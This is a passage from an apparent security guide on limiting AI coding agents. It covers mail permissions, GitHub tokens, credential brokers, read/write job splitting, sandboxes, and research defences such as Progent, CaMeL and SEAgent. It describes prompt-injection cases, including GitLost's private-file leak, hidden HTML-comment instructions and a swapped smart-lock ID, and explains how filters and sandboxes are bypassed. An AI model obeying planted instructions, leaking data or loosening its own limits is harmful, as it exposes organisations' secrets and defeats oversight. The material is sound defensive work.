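In Exchange, the Mail.ReadWrite permission lets an agent write drafts but not send them, so Microsoft's servers can enforce a drafts-only design. The permission also lets the agent read, change and delete existing mail, so it needs a scope that confines the agent to one mailbox. Mail.Send needs a scope even more, because without one a program can send as any user in the company. The scope limits which mailboxes the agent can send from, but not who can receive the message.

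These scopes are easy to cancel by mistake. An administrator can grant mail permissions in both Exchange and Entra, and the agent gets everything that either grant allows. An unscoped Entra grant covers every mailbox, so the limit in Exchange has no effect until someone removes that grant.

Microsoft's command for testing these permissions won't reveal the mistake, because it leaves out grants made in Entra. It also doesn't account for the 30 minutes to two hours that changes take to apply, so the test could show the correct limit while the agent is still using the old one. A better check is to wait two hours and then have the agent's own account attempt something forbidden.

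#### Amazon SES

AWS's *Identity and access management in Amazon SES* gives a policy that permits mail only to addresses in one domain, and the condition covers To, CC and BCC recipients. The match is case-sensitive, so an unexpected capital letter could let a message past a list of forbidden addresses. The company should list permitted addresses instead, because a mismatch there only causes a refusal.

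The administrator also has to choose which sending actions to allow. In the current version of SES, the action for bulk email requires a template but has no recipient condition, so a policy that limits recipients should leave it out. In the older version, AWS lists an action that requires a template and also accepts a recipient condition. An agent restricted to that action, one list of recipients and one template it can't edit could send very little else. But AWS's guide mentions the recipient condition only for two other sending actions, so the company should test this combination with a forbidden address before relying on it.

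### What each limit stops and leaves open

| Design | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Mail that no person has chosen to send | A person who sends without reading closely |
| Fixed recipients | Mail to an attacker's own address | Colleagues or other agents who act on the message, and permitted addresses that forward mail outside |
| Fixed templates without free text or attachments | Files, most secrets and persuasive text | A genuine notice sent to the wrong person or too often |
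| Delay before sending | Messages that someone notices in time | Messages that nobody checks |
| Sending cap | Mass mailing | The first few messages, any of which may carry a secret |

Limiting email to fixed recipients suits an agent that reports to a known team. Allowing only individual addresses is safer than allowing a whole domain, because a domain may include mailing lists with outside members and addresses that turn incoming mail into public tickets.

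Templates suit routine notices, such as a message that a build has finished. Most have blanks for details that change, and a hijacked agent could put a password in any blank that accepts free text. SES has no condition that checks what the agent enters. The company would need its own service to fill the blanks, ideally by looking up the values from a record number that the agent supplies.

### A cap of five messages an hour

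Suppose the company caps the agent at 5 messages an hour and discovers a hijack after two hours. The agent can have sent at most 5 × 2 = 10 messages. This is a large improvement if the attacker wanted to send false invoices to thousands of customers, but it doesn't protect the private configuration file, which the agent could have sent in its first message.

The limit of 10 also holds only if the cap applies to any 60-minute period. If the counter resets on the hour, an agent hijacked from 10:30 to 12:30 could send 15, because that period includes parts of three clock hours.

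A cap should count recipients, because otherwise one message could go to the entire customer list. Microsoft's *Configure outbound spam policies in EOP* describes how Exchange Online does this, with separate limits for external recipients per hour, internal recipients per hour and all recipients per day. Entering 0 applies the default limits instead of blocking outside mail.

Ordinary email sending limits are far too high for an agent. A security benchmark in Tenable's *2.1.15 (L1) Ensure outbound anti-spam message limits are in place* recommends limits of 500 external recipients an hour and 1,000 recipients a day. These limits are meant to catch accounts that suddenly send in bulk, but a hijacked agent could email 1,000 outsiders in two hours without exceeding them.

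Much lower caps are possible. According to CPCC's *Exchange Online Anti-Spam Sending Limits*, one college limits some students to 10 external recipients an hour and blocks anyone who exceeds the limit from sending until the next day. With that penalty and a cap of 5, a hijacked agent that tried to email a sixth outsider in the first hour would be blocked until the next day. An attacker would have to stay within the cap to send all 10 messages.

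If the mail service holds each message for an hour, only 5 messages leave instead of 10. The messages from the second hour are still waiting when the company discovers the hijack, and someone can delete them. To catch the first message, the delay would have to be longer than the company takes to discover a hijack, which is impractical for most support work.

Combining the cap with a fixed template protects secrets much better than the cap alone. Suppose the agent's only choice in each message is one of 8 status values. Each message then conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, leaving aside its timing. A random key of 40 characters, each drawn from 64 symbols, contains 40 × log₂ 64 = 240 bits. The agent could send this key in a single free-text message, but with the template it would need 80 messages, which would take about 16 hours at 5 an hour.

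### If the agent answers support mail

The agent in the example answers public issues and needs no mail tool, so the company should remove both the tool and its credential from the build machine. If the company later wants an agent to answer support mail, most of these limits will be a poor fit, because customers' addresses aren't known in advance and a useful answer needs free text.

The company could let the agent reply only to the person who wrote in, and have the mail service take the address from the original message instead of from the agent. This protects other people from unwanted mail. But anyone can write to a support mailbox, so an attacker can become a permitted recipient by writing in.

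The harm a reply can do then depends on what the agent could read while writing it. An agent with access to the whole mailbox could send the attacker other customers' messages, while one that sees only a single conversation and the public documentation could reveal almost nothing. The Gmail and Exchange permissions described here don't restrict an agent to a single conversation, so the company would need a small service that holds the mailbox credential and gives the agent one conversation at a time. That service could also refuse attachments and allow only one reply to each incoming message. A person should still send any reply that promises money or asks the customer to sign in somewhere, since a hijacked agent could write either under the company's real name.

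## Issue credentials that fit the task

The invented company's agent only has to read public issues and comment on them, yet its credentials let it change code in 40 repositories and manage cloud users. The company can delete the credentials the agent doesn't need. For each one it keeps, it has to decide whose identity the agent uses, what the credential covers and how long it lasts.

### Whose identity the agent uses

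A coding agent can sign in as a developer, through a service account shared with other programs, or under its own identity.

| | Borrowed developer login | Shared service account | Separate agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Everything the developer can do, unless the token is narrower | Everything that any of the programs needs | What this agent needs |
| Audit trail | The developer's name, whoever acted | The account's name, but not which program used it | The agent's name |
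| Revocation | May interrupt the developer's own work | Stops every program that uses the account | Stops only this agent |

Borrowing a person's login takes almost no setup, but the agent then depends on that person staying in their job. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a personal token stops working when its creator loses access to the resource. The invented company's agent would fail when the engineer who set it up left, and a manager who knew this might put off closing the engineer's account. For long-lived integrations, GitHub recommends a GitHub App, a registered program with its own identity and permissions. An organisation installs the app on the repositories it chooses.

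A service account shared by several programs keeps working through staff changes, but it tends to accumulate permissions because any permission added for one program also goes to the others. If the agent is hijacked, cancelling the account's credential may also stop the company's software releases, so the person responding has a reason to hesitate.

A separate identity avoids these problems, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do. An agent with an organisation owner's rights can do as much damage as the owner. The service's log won't show which issue the agent was reading when it acted, so each job should record the issue number. The administrator should also check that the agent doesn't share its credential with other agents, as those made from one Microsoft Entra template do.

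### Delegated access

An agent with its own identity may still work on behalf of different people. With delegated access, the service lets it do only what both the agent and the current user may do. For an agent *a* and a user *u*:

Allowed = Priv(*a*) ∩ Priv(*u*)

Suppose the agent may read and comment on issues in repositories A, B and C. An employee may do the same in B, C and D, and may also delete D. When the agent works for her, it can read and comment on issues in B and C. It can't access A, because she can't, or D, because its own grant doesn't include it.

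A GitHub personal token can't give an agent more access than the token's creator has. For example, a token with the scope for administering an organisation gives no administrative access if its creator isn't an owner of that organisation. This limits what the agent can do, but it still acts under the creator's name rather than a separate identity.

Limiting an agent to the intersection of its own permissions and the user's is only useful if at least one of the two sets is narrow. In AppOmni's first ServiceNow demonstration, the user was an administrator, so only narrower permissions for the agents would have helped.

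When a stranger's issue starts the job, it is less obvious who the user is. If the service treats the engineer who installed the automation as the user, the job can access every private repository that both the engineer and the agent can read. Treating the stranger as the user limits the job to public material and follows the rule David C passed on, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote its input. The invented company can get much the same result by never giving this agent access to private repositories.

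### GitHub's tokens

GitHub offers personal tokens of two kinds, tokens for apps, and tokens that it creates for each build job.

| Token | Repositories it can reach | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token | Every one its creator can access | No expiry unless the creator sets one |
| Fine-grained personal token | Chosen ones belonging to one user or organisation, plus reading all public ones | Set by the creator, who can choose no expiry |
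| App installation token | Those where the organisation installed the app, or fewer | 1 hour |
| Build-job token | The one that contains the job's definition | Until the job ends, with a maximum of 6 hours on GitHub's machines or 24 hours on a company's own |

#### Personal tokens

GitHub's classic tokens are a poor choice for an agent because they cannot be restricted to particular repositories. When it announced fine-grained tokens, GitHub (2022) noted that organisation owners could neither see nor control classic tokens. Owners can now block classic tokens from their organisation and require approval for each fine-grained token, which can read only public resources until approved.

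GitHub lets people share links that fill in the form for a fine-grained token. These links set the token to expire after 30 days by default, but they can specify up to 366 days or no expiry. An organisation can set a shorter maximum. GitHub also deletes personal tokens that have been unused for a year, but that won't remove one that an agent uses every day.

#### Installation tokens

An installation token lets a program act as a GitHub App. The program requesting it can limit the token to specific repositories (up to 500) and to some of the app's permissions. If it doesn't specify permissions, GitHub gives the token every permission the app has, so a token that lasts only an hour can still have broad access.

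The program requests these tokens using the app's private key, which works until someone revokes it. Anyone who holds the key can create new tokens, so the one-hour limit offers little protection if the agent can read the key.

#### Build-job tokens

A build-job token is an installation token that GitHub creates before each job starts. Nobody has to store or replace it, and it can't access the organisation's other private repositories.

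The default permissions of GitHub's GITHUB_TOKEN depend on a setting. According to a July 2025 copy of GitHub's reference page *Permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN*, the permissive default lets the token read and write code, issues, pull requests and packages. The restricted default lets it read code, packages and basic repository information. When a pull request comes from a public fork (someone else's copy of the repository), the token has read access at most.

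That last limit applies to pull requests, so it doesn't protect a job that starts when a stranger opens an issue. Under the permissive default, an agent answering the issue could have write access to the code. The administrator should choose the restricted default and list each job's required permissions in the file that defines the job.

### Which permission each action needs

The table uses the permission names for GitHub's fine-grained tokens.

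| Action | Permission | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read an issue | Issues, read | Reading every issue in the chosen repositories |
| Comment on an issue | Issues, write | Editing and closing issues |
| Push a branch | Contents, write | Changing any branch that no rule protects |
| Change a workflow file | Contents and Workflows, both write | Changing what build jobs do with their secrets |
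| Manage an organisation's members | Members, write | Inviting and removing people, if the token's creator is an owner |

GitHub protects workflow files, which define build jobs, with a separate permission from the rest of the code. In *Control permissions does not allow adding workflow files*, an older post on GitHub's community forum, a user describes trying to add one with a build-job token. The token could write to Contents and Actions, but GitHub refused the push because the token lacked the Workflows permission.

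A hijacked agent with only Contents access cannot rewrite a workflow file directly. But it can change the scripts and tests that many build jobs run from elsewhere in the repository. The required human review of access files should therefore also cover scripts that run with secrets.

Someone who wants an agent to change one harmless repository setting might give it the Administration permission. According to *Fine-grained repository permissions*, an unofficial guide, that permission also allows the agent to change the repository's access, rules and visibility, and to delete the repository. A hijacked agent could use the permission to remove the branch protection meant to contain it. Unless administration is the agent's job, a person should change the setting.

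### The extra access behind GitLost

In the GitLost attack, described earlier, a stranger's issue led an agent running on GitHub Agentic Workflows to publish a file from a private repository. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, an agent's GitHub tools can by default read only the repository where the job runs and all public repositories. To let them read other private repositories, a team has to supply a personal token or a GitHub App. The workflow that Levi tested had this extra access.

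A token that covered only the public repository would have prevented the leak. The agent might still have followed the planted instruction, but GitHub would have refused its request for the private file. A shorter token lifetime would not have helped, because the agent read the file and published it in a single run.

Agentic Workflows also has a setting that controls which repositories the agent's GitHub tools may read. By default, they may read every repository the token can reach. Limiting them to public repositories, or to the current one, would also have stopped this attack. The company should narrow both the token and the setting. The setting applies only to the GitHub tools, while the token's limits hold even if the agent finds another way to use the token.

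In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi says organisations grant broader access to give an agent context from related code. An agent that answers public issues should lose little with a narrower token, since a public reply should rarely depend on private code.

GitHub knew that Noma would publish the finding. In early July 2026, The Next Web's report on Levi's work said that GitHub had not answered The Register's questions or added the warning Noma proposed about sharing keys between repositories. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a vendor's newsletter, says that GitHub later updated its documentation but that Noma considers the design flaw unresolved. Teams using the service should therefore check their own settings instead of waiting for a patch.

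GitLost is only a vendor's demonstration, but attackers are already trying similar methods. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports prompt injection attempts in public repositories that use AI tools from several makers. One attacker put the instruction in an HTML comment, which the model can read but GitHub doesn't display on the issue page. A maintainer who looks at an issue before assigning it to the agent could easily miss it, so reviewing issues is a poor substitute for giving the agent a token with narrow permissions.

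### Keep the credential outside the agent's environment

A narrow token can still do harm if an attacker steals it. A credential broker prevents this by using the credential on the agent's behalf without showing it to the agent:

1. The broker stores the credential outside the agent's environment.
2. The agent sends the broker a request. The request contains no credential, or only one that works with the broker and nowhere else.
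3. The broker checks whether its rules permit the operation.
4. It attaches the real credential and sends the request to the service.
5. It returns the service's answer to the agent, without the credential.

The proxy in Anthropic's cloud sessions works this way. GitHub Agentic Workflows has two brokers, each in its own container (an isolated environment for running a program). A gateway holds the credentials for MCP servers, and a proxy can hold the key for the language model. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that an ordinary build job keeps such secrets in environment variables and files that every process on the machine can see.

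With a broker, the attacker can't copy the credential and use it elsewhere or after the session ends. But during the session, the agent can still request anything the broker's rules permit, so a broker holding an equally broad token would not have stopped the GitLost attack.

A broker may also be unable to tell the agent from other programs running beside it. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that the model proxy is not a separate check on code already running in the agent's container. If the agent installs a malicious package, that package may be able to use the proxy too.

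Hiding every secret from a coding agent without breaking it takes some effort. Coding agents need compilers and other programs from the machine, and many agents stop working if an administrator simply puts them in a container. GitHub's solution lets the agent see much of the machine's file system while hiding selected parts. In one mode, the agent can also read and write the home directory, where command-line programs often save their logins. The administrator should check that directory before assuming the agent can't reach any secrets.

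### Separate reading from writing

The company can also split the agent's work into two jobs, so that the one that reads a stranger's text can't change anything:

1. The reading job receives the issue. It has a read-only token for one repository and no other secrets.
2. The agent records what it wants to do in a fixed format, for instance with one field for the operation and another for the text of a comment.
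3. The reading job ends.
4. A writing job, which contains no agent, checks the result with ordinary code. It refuses any operation that isn't on its list, any target other than the original issue and any text that is too long.
5. If the result passes, the writing job posts the comment with its own credential.

The writing job must treat the comment only as text to post. If it passed the text to a second agent with write access, the planted instruction could hijack that agent instead.

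#### How GitHub Agentic Workflows does it

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent runs in a job with read-only permissions and saves its proposed changes in a file. After the agent finishes, separate jobs carry out the changes, each with the permissions for one kind of operation. The job that adds a comment can write to issues, while the job that opens a pull request can write to code and pull requests.

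Before anything is written, ordinary code checks that the team allows the operations the agent has proposed and that their number is within the team's limit, such as three pull requests per run. The service can also remove links and recognisable secrets from the text.

In another job, a second AI agent looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of the team's rules. If it finds a problem, the workflow fails and nothing is published. Planted text might fool this agent too, but it has no write access, so the most it can do is approve something it should have blocked, and the fixed limits would still apply.

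GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), which sets out the rules for this handover, was still a working draft on 1 October, so teams should check it for changes when they update the service.

#### What can still get through

A fixed format restricts an agent's actions much better than it restricts the text the agent writes. If one field accepts free text, a hijacked agent can fill it with anything it has read. In the GitLost test, the agent leaked data through the comment tool that the workflow needed for its normal job. A filter that looks for keys and links may let an ordinary private document through.

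The reading job therefore needs to be free of private data as well as credentials. An agent that answers issues can usually still read files and publish text after the split, so the most important restriction is on which files it can read.

### The invented company's new credentials

The company gives its issue agent its own GitHub App, installed only on the public repositories. The app's only write permission is for issues. The company then replaces the agent's old access as follows.

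| Old access | New access |
|---|---|
| An engineer's token, which can write to 40 repositories for 90 days | The reading job gets a build-job token that can read one public repository until the job ends. The writing job gets an installation token that can write to issues in that repository for an hour |
| Root on the build machine | An ordinary account in a container on a temporary machine |
| Cloud role | None |
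| Staging database password | None, and the database team changes the password |
| Mail tool | None, and the mail administrator cancels its credential |

When a stranger opens an issue, the reading job fetches it along with the public code. A broker holds the key for the language model. The agent writes a reply, and the reading job ends. The writing job checks the reply, then requests an installation token that can only write to issues in this repository. The writing job takes the issue number from the event that started the job, so the agent can't redirect the reply to another issue. The comment appears under the agent's own name.

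The app's private key must stay out of the reading job. If an attacker stole it, they could write to issues in all the public repositories until someone revoked the key. They couldn't change code or open a private repository, because the company never gave the app those permissions.

A hijacked agent could no longer create a cloud user or email a private file, but it could still write a false or offensive reply under the company's name. The writing job can reject links outside the company's own documentation, but it can't detect incorrect technical advice. The company could have a person post answers that give security advice.

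#### A rough measure of exposure

Multiplying the number of repositories a token covers by its lifetime in hours gives a rough measure of how much a stolen copy exposes:

- old token: 40 repositories × 90 days × 24 hours = 86,400 repository-hours;
- new installation token: 1 repository × 1 hour = 1 repository-hour.

These figures compare single stolen tokens, but the company will issue many of the new ones. If the agent answers 20 issues a day, the company will issue 1,800 installation tokens in 90 days, for a total of up to 1,800 repository-hours. That is still 1/48 of the old token's total.

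The old figure also assumes that nobody notices the theft. If the company cancels the token after three days, the exposure is 40 × 72 = 2,880 repository-hours, so the token's lifetime matters most when a theft goes undetected.

The measure gives reading a public issue the same weight as changing private code, and it counts every hour equally. An attacker can copy a whole repository in minutes, so a one-hour limit on a token may not protect the code. The measure also leaves out other credentials the token might lead to, such as a password in a private file or the app's own key.

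The shorter lifetime reduces the exposure score by a factor of 2,160, while covering fewer repositories reduces it by a factor of 40. But scope matters more than lifetime against an attack like GitLost. A hijacked agent could still leak a private file with a one-hour token for all 40 repositories, even though that token scores only 40. When an agent reads strangers' text, the administrator should narrow the token's scope before shortening its lifetime.

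### What narrower credentials cost

Short-lived tokens can expire before the work is finished. On the page for GitHub's tool for creating installation tokens, grossag (2024) reported that long software builds could no longer fetch repositories after the first hour. Another participant confirmed that the token can't be extended. The build has to request a new one partway through, so someone has to write and maintain code to do that. That code should run outside the agent's environment, or the agent may be able to reach the app's key.

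Such problems can push a team back to a broader credential. For jobs that run for more than 24 hours on a company's own machines, GitHub's documentation suggests using a personal token. Fine-grained tokens also lack some features of classic ones. For instance, they can't work with several organisations at once or with GitHub Packages, GitHub's service for distributing software. A team that needs one of these features could give a classic token to a separate job that doesn't run an agent.

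Splitting the work also has drawbacks. GitHub says its version adds one extra job to each run. The agent also can't see the result of a write and correct it, because it has already stopped. This matters little for a comment, but more when an agent has to push a change, wait for the tests and fix whatever fails. The reading job could run the tests before it proposes the change, if they don't need secrets.

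Some tasks will fail at first because nobody anticipated a permission they need. GitHub's reference pages list the permissions for most operations, and Agentic Workflows has a staged mode that shows what the agent would change without changing it. When a real task fails, the administrator should check that the task is legitimate before adding only the missing permission, because the refusal may also mean that a hijacked agent tried something it shouldn't.

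An agent that fixes bugs across several private repositories needs more access than the issue agent. The company should give it a separate app and let only employees start its jobs. An installation token can then cover the two or three repositories that a fix involves. Strangers' text may still reach this agent, for example if an employee asks it to fix a bug that a customer reported. In that case, the employee could describe the bug in their own words instead of passing on the customer's text.

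For a small team, creating an app and storing its key may be more work than the issue agent is worth. The team could instead use the build-job tokens that GitHub creates automatically and limits to one repository, with read access in the reading job and permission to write to issues in the writing job. The agent's comments would then appear under the name GitHub uses for all build jobs, so the team would have to check the job records to see which comments the agent wrote.

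## Enforce limits outside the model and reserve approvals for rare actions

The invented company's issue agent now has narrow credentials, but it still runs commands on a machine and writes text the public can read. Software outside the model has to limit both.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a permission boundary

Instructing the agent to "never email anyone outside the company" makes a forbidden email less likely but can't rule one out, because the model may follow the attacker's text instead.

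Computer security normally depends on parts that behave the same way every time. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops a processor from running stored data as a program. They ask the reader to imagine a defence built on a no-execute bit that worked only with some probability. Training a model never to do something also works only with some probability.

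Instructions are still worth writing, since an agent that knows the rules wastes less time on calls the system will refuse. But the refusal has to come from something that doesn't interpret the attacker's text. The harness can check a call before it runs, and a sandbox can restrict what the call does while it runs. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares the information available at these two points.

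| Action | What a rule on the tool call can check | What a sandbox can check |
|---|---|---|
| Write a file | The path that the agent gave | Whether the file at that path is writable |
| Send a web request | The name of the service and the content | The network destination |
| Run a shell command | The text of the command | The files and connections that the command tries to use |

The company needs both a sandbox and rules on the text of commands. A harmless-looking command can run a script that opens a private file, which a rule on the command's text would miss but a sandbox could block. However, the sandbox can't detect whether a message to a permitted service contains a secret.

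### Restrict files, root access and network destinations

The issue agent's sandbox should contain a copy of the public code and the programs needed to examine it. The agent can write to a temporary folder. It should not be able to read the home directory, where command-line programs keep their logins, or change the harness's settings, where it could add an allow rule that loosens its own limits.

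The agent should run as an ordinary user, because root can often change or remove the restrictions. If the tests need extra software, the company can install it before the agent starts.

The safest network setting blocks everything except the few destinations the task needs. On a cloud machine, the block should include the internal address that issues temporary keys for the machine's role. Allowing a broad destination can undo much of the benefit. For example, an agent that can reach all of GitHub can send data to anyone who reads GitHub, which is how the attackers in "Comment and Control" got credentials out.

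The restrictions also have to cover every tool, including file-reading tools like the one that ran outside the sandbox in Microsoft's lab test.

Claude Code and Codex CLI both combine a sandbox with approval prompts. *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive mode in which both tools pause before any action that would go outside the sandbox, unless a saved allow rule covers it. A developer may be using a different mode. The paper cites an Anthropic announcement that auto mode, which replaces many of the user's approvals with an automatic check, is now the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans. An administrator should therefore record the mode and sandbox settings on each machine as well as the product's name.

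### What a sandbox cannot stop

A sandbox can't prevent misuse of a service that the task requires. Singh and Srinivasa tested this with a coding agent that had to upload a status report. Text planted in the project told the agent to send a secret to the same approved service.

They tested one locally hosted model in one set of 110 runs and another of 300. They observed no harm from the attacks when the agent ran in a strict sandbox with no network access. But the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in the smaller set and 12 of 24 in the larger one, and every failed run needed an upload.

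They then added a program outside the sandbox that sent requests to approved destinations on the agent's behalf. This made the uploads work again, but the theft of secrets also succeeded again. They point out that authorizing a destination does not authorize the data sent to it.

Checking the content helped, but how well it worked depended on the rule. A filter that looked for complete lines from the secret file let every legitimate upload through, but two attacks in the larger set got past it by sending the secret without the rest of its line. In a separate test of 12 runs, a rule that accepted only one exact report blocked both attacks but also rejected two harmless variations in formatting. When the researchers made the rule ignore such variations, it accepted both variations and still blocked the attacks, though that test had only four runs.

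These studies are too small to show how often each defence would fail elsewhere, but they show that the mechanism fails in a predictable way. The issue agent has the same weakness because its job is to publish comments, and no network rule can stop it from publishing something it shouldn't. The company's best protection is still to keep private data out of the reading job.

### Rules on the tool and its arguments

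A rule that checks a call's arguments (details such as the recipient) as well as the tool can permit only the emails that a task needs, while a rule that checks only the tool has to permit every email or none.

Suppose the company builds a second agent that emails the build team when a build finishes. The harness should allow a call only if all of these are true:

- the tool is the mail tool;
- every address in To, CC and BCC is on the build team's list;
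- the template is "build finished";
- the status is one of eight permitted values;
- there is no attachment.

It should refuse every other call. For a call *c*, a recipient list *R* and a set of status values *V*:

Allow(*c*) ⇔ tool(*c*) = mail ∧ recipients(*c*) ⊆ *R* ∧ template(*c*) = build finished ∧ status(*c*) ∈ *V* ∧ attachments(*c*) = ∅

This rule checks only the calls the agent makes through the harness, so it would have missed postmark-mcp's hidden recipient. The mail service should enforce the recipient limit too.

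#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies such rules to every tool call. It checks rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that matches neither. The agent receives an explanation of the refusal, so it can carry on with the user's task.

Writing rules for every possible task by hand would be impractical, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. By then an attacker may have influenced the model, so an SMT solver, a program that settles questions of logic, compares the old and new rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the rules *P* allow, Progent applies a change to *P′* automatically only when:

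*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent requires approval for any change that would allow a new call, such as adding permission to send email. But if the agent learns that the user's chat name is "alice", Progent can restrict messages to alice without asking anyone.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. They used GPT-4o, now an old model, and automatically approved every proposed expansion to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Singh and Srinivasa report that in the same evaluation, the agent completed 76.3% of tasks when there was no attack, down from 79.4%, and 61.3% when under attack, up from 54.0%.

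Most of the protection came from the initial rules. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when those rules stayed fixed throughout the task, and none succeeded when a security-conscious person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. Only 6% of proposed changes were expansions, so the person had relatively little to review.

On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle to tell the tools apart without knowing in advance which to trust.

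Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as a false answer in a comment that the agent is allowed to post. The two benchmarks also provide little evidence about shell commands. A shell call's single argument can contain a whole program, and an attacker can usually write the same action in many ways. It is safer to give the agent specific tools instead of a shell, or to rely on the sandbox where the agent needs a shell.

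### Designs that track where data came from

A rule that checks each call in isolation can't distinguish a recipient address supplied by the user from one found in an issue a stranger filed. Some designs record where the address came from and use that to decide whether to allow the call.

#### CaMeL

Google and academic researchers introduced CaMeL in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it divides an agent's work:

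1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
2. A second model, which has no tools, handles outside text, for instance by summarising it.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks the company's rules before each tool call.

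If an employee asks for an emailed summary of an issue, the program reads the issue, has the second model summarise it, and sends the result to that employee. Text in the issue can't add another email, because the planning model never receives that text.

The issue can still affect the summary's content and sometimes the details of a call. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated smart lock. The owner asked a CaMeL agent to give his daughter access, using the identity number in a recent message. The agent followed the right steps, but text planted in the message replaced the daughter's number with the attacker's. The rules in the third step exist for such cases. In the email example, a rule could block any recipient whose address came from an issue.

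The design also suits some tasks much better than others. A planning model can set out in advance the steps for summarising an issue, but fixing a bug often requires seeing one test result before choosing the next step. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when a user asked a CaMeL agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, the planning model wrote a loop that could carry out whatever the file asked for. With CaMeL's rules switched off, attacks succeeded in two trials of this task.

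#### The 2026 mandatory access control framework

Under mandatory access control, a central policy determines which actions are allowed, and individual programs can't change it. Ji and colleagues apply this idea to agents in a system called SEAgent.

In SEAgent, an administrator or a language model first labels each tool, and a person checks the model's labels. The labels cover what the tool acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how much harm it could do, and whether its output is trustworthy and private. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools have passed information to which others and compares it with its rules before each tool call.

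One of its rules blocks the agent from sending an email if it has read highly sensitive personal data earlier in the task. A similar rule that blocks public comments once the agent has read a private repository would have stopped GitLost. This rule doesn't require anyone to recognise the planted instruction or the secret.

Another rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive change that follows from unfiltered outside text. The administrator would have to label commenting as low sensitivity so that the issue agent could reply to strangers. That label would exempt comments from this rule, so the company would still need the rule about private files.

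SEAgent allows a call when no rule matches it, so a missing rule or a wrong label can let a harmful call through. Progent blocks unmatched calls by default, which is safer for an agent with a narrow job.

### What the protection costs in completed tasks

| Design and test | Attack success, without and with it | Tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9%, 1.0% | 79.4%, 76.3% |
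| CaMeL, original AgentDojo results as Singh and Srinivasa cite them | No figure cited | 84%, 77% |
| CaMeL, systems of several agents | 12.9%, 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer, on a separate set of tasks |
| SEAgent | 39.14%, 0% on AgentDojo | 72.97%, 68.29% on API-Bank |

The attack and completion figures for SEAgent come from different benchmarks, which makes the result harder to judge because a system that refused everything would also score 0% for attacks. The average also hides a drop from 74.39% to 50.00% on tasks that needed two tools, although the score rose on tasks that needed one tool or at least three.

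Ji and colleagues found only two false alarms in a related test, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so the label would remove the protection along with the false alarms.

CaMeL's effect on task completion varies widely between tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 tasks that required several agents to cooperate. CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent completed 59. Both systems had to be adapted for that test, which may explain part of the difference from CaMeL's original result. But *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports that, in its own reruns, CaMeL's rules stopped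 every attack and task completion collapsed. Without the rules, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models.

Peters-Gill and colleagues later also found a gap in CaMeL's guarantee when they connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read a database that contained a planted instruction, and the coordinating agent included the result in its request to the agent that sent messages. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it emailed the data to an outsider. The researchers' extension to CaMeL passes outside data between agents separately from instructions, and the interpreter enforces the separation. None of their attacks succeeded against the extension, which reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

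Other 2026 systems try to keep the security while completing more tasks. The system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses a programming language's type checks to control where information can go, and doesn't need CaMeL's separate planning model. It completed roughly as many tasks as CaMeL and blocked every attack except one, which AgentDojo counted as successful because the agent quoted a hotel review to the user. *The LLMbda Calculus* claims that its own design achieves near-perfect security with no loss of completed tasks. Both results come from the systems' own developers, and neither involved everyday coding work.

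Whether the limits are worth their drawbacks depends partly on the model. In the tests with several agents, no attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, so CaMeL had nothing to stop. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a similar result for a strict list of permitted calls in simulated banking. Two current models already resisted the planted instructions, and the list reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient. That test had only 20 cases for each setting and used a known attack. CAISI's test showed that attacks written for a particular model can succeed far more often, so these results are a weak reason to remove the limits.

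Simple fixed rules should barely restrict the issue agent's useful work, since every reply goes to the issue that started the job. A system like CaMeL makes more sense for an agent that reads strangers' text and must also use private data or privileged tools.

### Treat approvals as a scarce resource

Some actions are legitimate but too risky to allow automatically. A person can approve these if each request contains enough information to judge the action and requests don't arrive too often.

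Suppose the issue agent wants to answer a question about a security flaw. The approver should see:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity | The issue agent's own account, in a job that an outside user's issue started |
| Exact action | Post one comment, with its full text |
| Target | That issue, which anyone can read |
| Data leaving | The comment's text, and a list of the files that the agent read before writing it |

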